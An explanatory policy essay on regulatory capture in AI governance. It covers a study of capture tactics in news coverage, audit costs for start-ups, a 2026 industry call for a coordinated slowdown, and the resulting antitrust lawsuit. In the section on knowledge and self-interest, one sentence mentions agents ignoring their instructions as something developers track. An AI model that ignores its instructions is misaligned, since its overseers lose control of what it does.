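Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from around the time of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They found 249 instances across the 100 articles. The Reuters reports averaged about two each around the first two summits and about three around Paris. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles.

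The count is better evidence of what journalists report than of how often companies succeed. The researchers took the other 25 articles from their own collection of articles about capture, and lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The list is also broad enough to include companies that ignore copyright or privacy law. Two people coded each article. They at first agreed completely on only 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers say that the study does not measure how much capture occurs.

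A better test of influence would compare companies' requests with successive treaty drafts. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) makes a similar comparison, matching lobby groups' position papers with politicians' speeches and amendments. Researchers could compare companies' comments on the Framework Convention with its published drafts in the same way. A match would not prove influence, because the wording in both might come from another source.

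### Knowledge and self-interest

Governments need companies' help because developers know things outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing and how often an agent has ignored its instructions. Without this knowledge, governments could write rules that require an impossible test or fail to cover a serious danger. The chemical weapons inspections suggest that companies can contribute such knowledge without deciding a treaty's aims.

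The usual objection comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). An AI company might want weak rules that it can meet without changing anything, or strict rules that its rivals cannot afford. If an audit costs $20 million, a developer earning $10 billion a year spends 0.2% of its revenue on it, while a start-up earning $50 million spends 40%.

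A large company's support for strict rules is therefore weak evidence of whether the rules are good. The audit might both protect the public and hurt the start-up. Governments could reduce the harm to start-ups by charging small firms less, or by exempting models clearly too weak to be dangerous.

Companies can also influence policy through the research that governments rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that developers pay for or carry out much of the research on AI, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Not every request for evidence is a delaying tactic, but these concerns give governments a reason to pay for their own experts and tests so they can check what companies tell them.

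### Calls for a slowdown and the antitrust lawsuit

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies asked for more restraint than governments were offering. They signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

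On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

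The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. Their lead lawyer also argues that private agreements between profit-making companies are a dangerous way to control AI, so the dispute is partly about who should set safety rules.

To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement. Public replies to an essay show that the executives liked the idea, but each company might still have decided independently what to do. Altman wrote that companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to start work on safety. The plaintiffs could present this as willingness to coordinate without permission, while OpenAI could say he meant work each company would do alone.

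Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Without one, a cautious lawyer might stop a company from sharing useful warnings. Senators had already sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The US administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their lead from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

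Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. One expert warned that industries had often used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not say how many experts replied, so these are informed opinions rather than survey results.

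The antitrust risk depends largely on what companies agree to do. Two developers probably face fairly little risk if they share a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a virus. Agreeing that neither will release a stronger model before June is much riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about whether safety can justify limiting competition. The court rejected engineers' claim that they had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe.

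Guidance or a review letter could therefore make joint testing easier but might not protect a coordinated pause. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. A US antitrust exemption would go further but would not protect companies from competition law in the EU or elsewhere.

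A treaty would avoid much of this difficulty. If states agreed to limit training and passed laws to enforce the limit, each company would slow down because the law required it, and would not need a deal with its rivals. Governments would also decide how long the slowdown lasted and whether smaller developers had to join.
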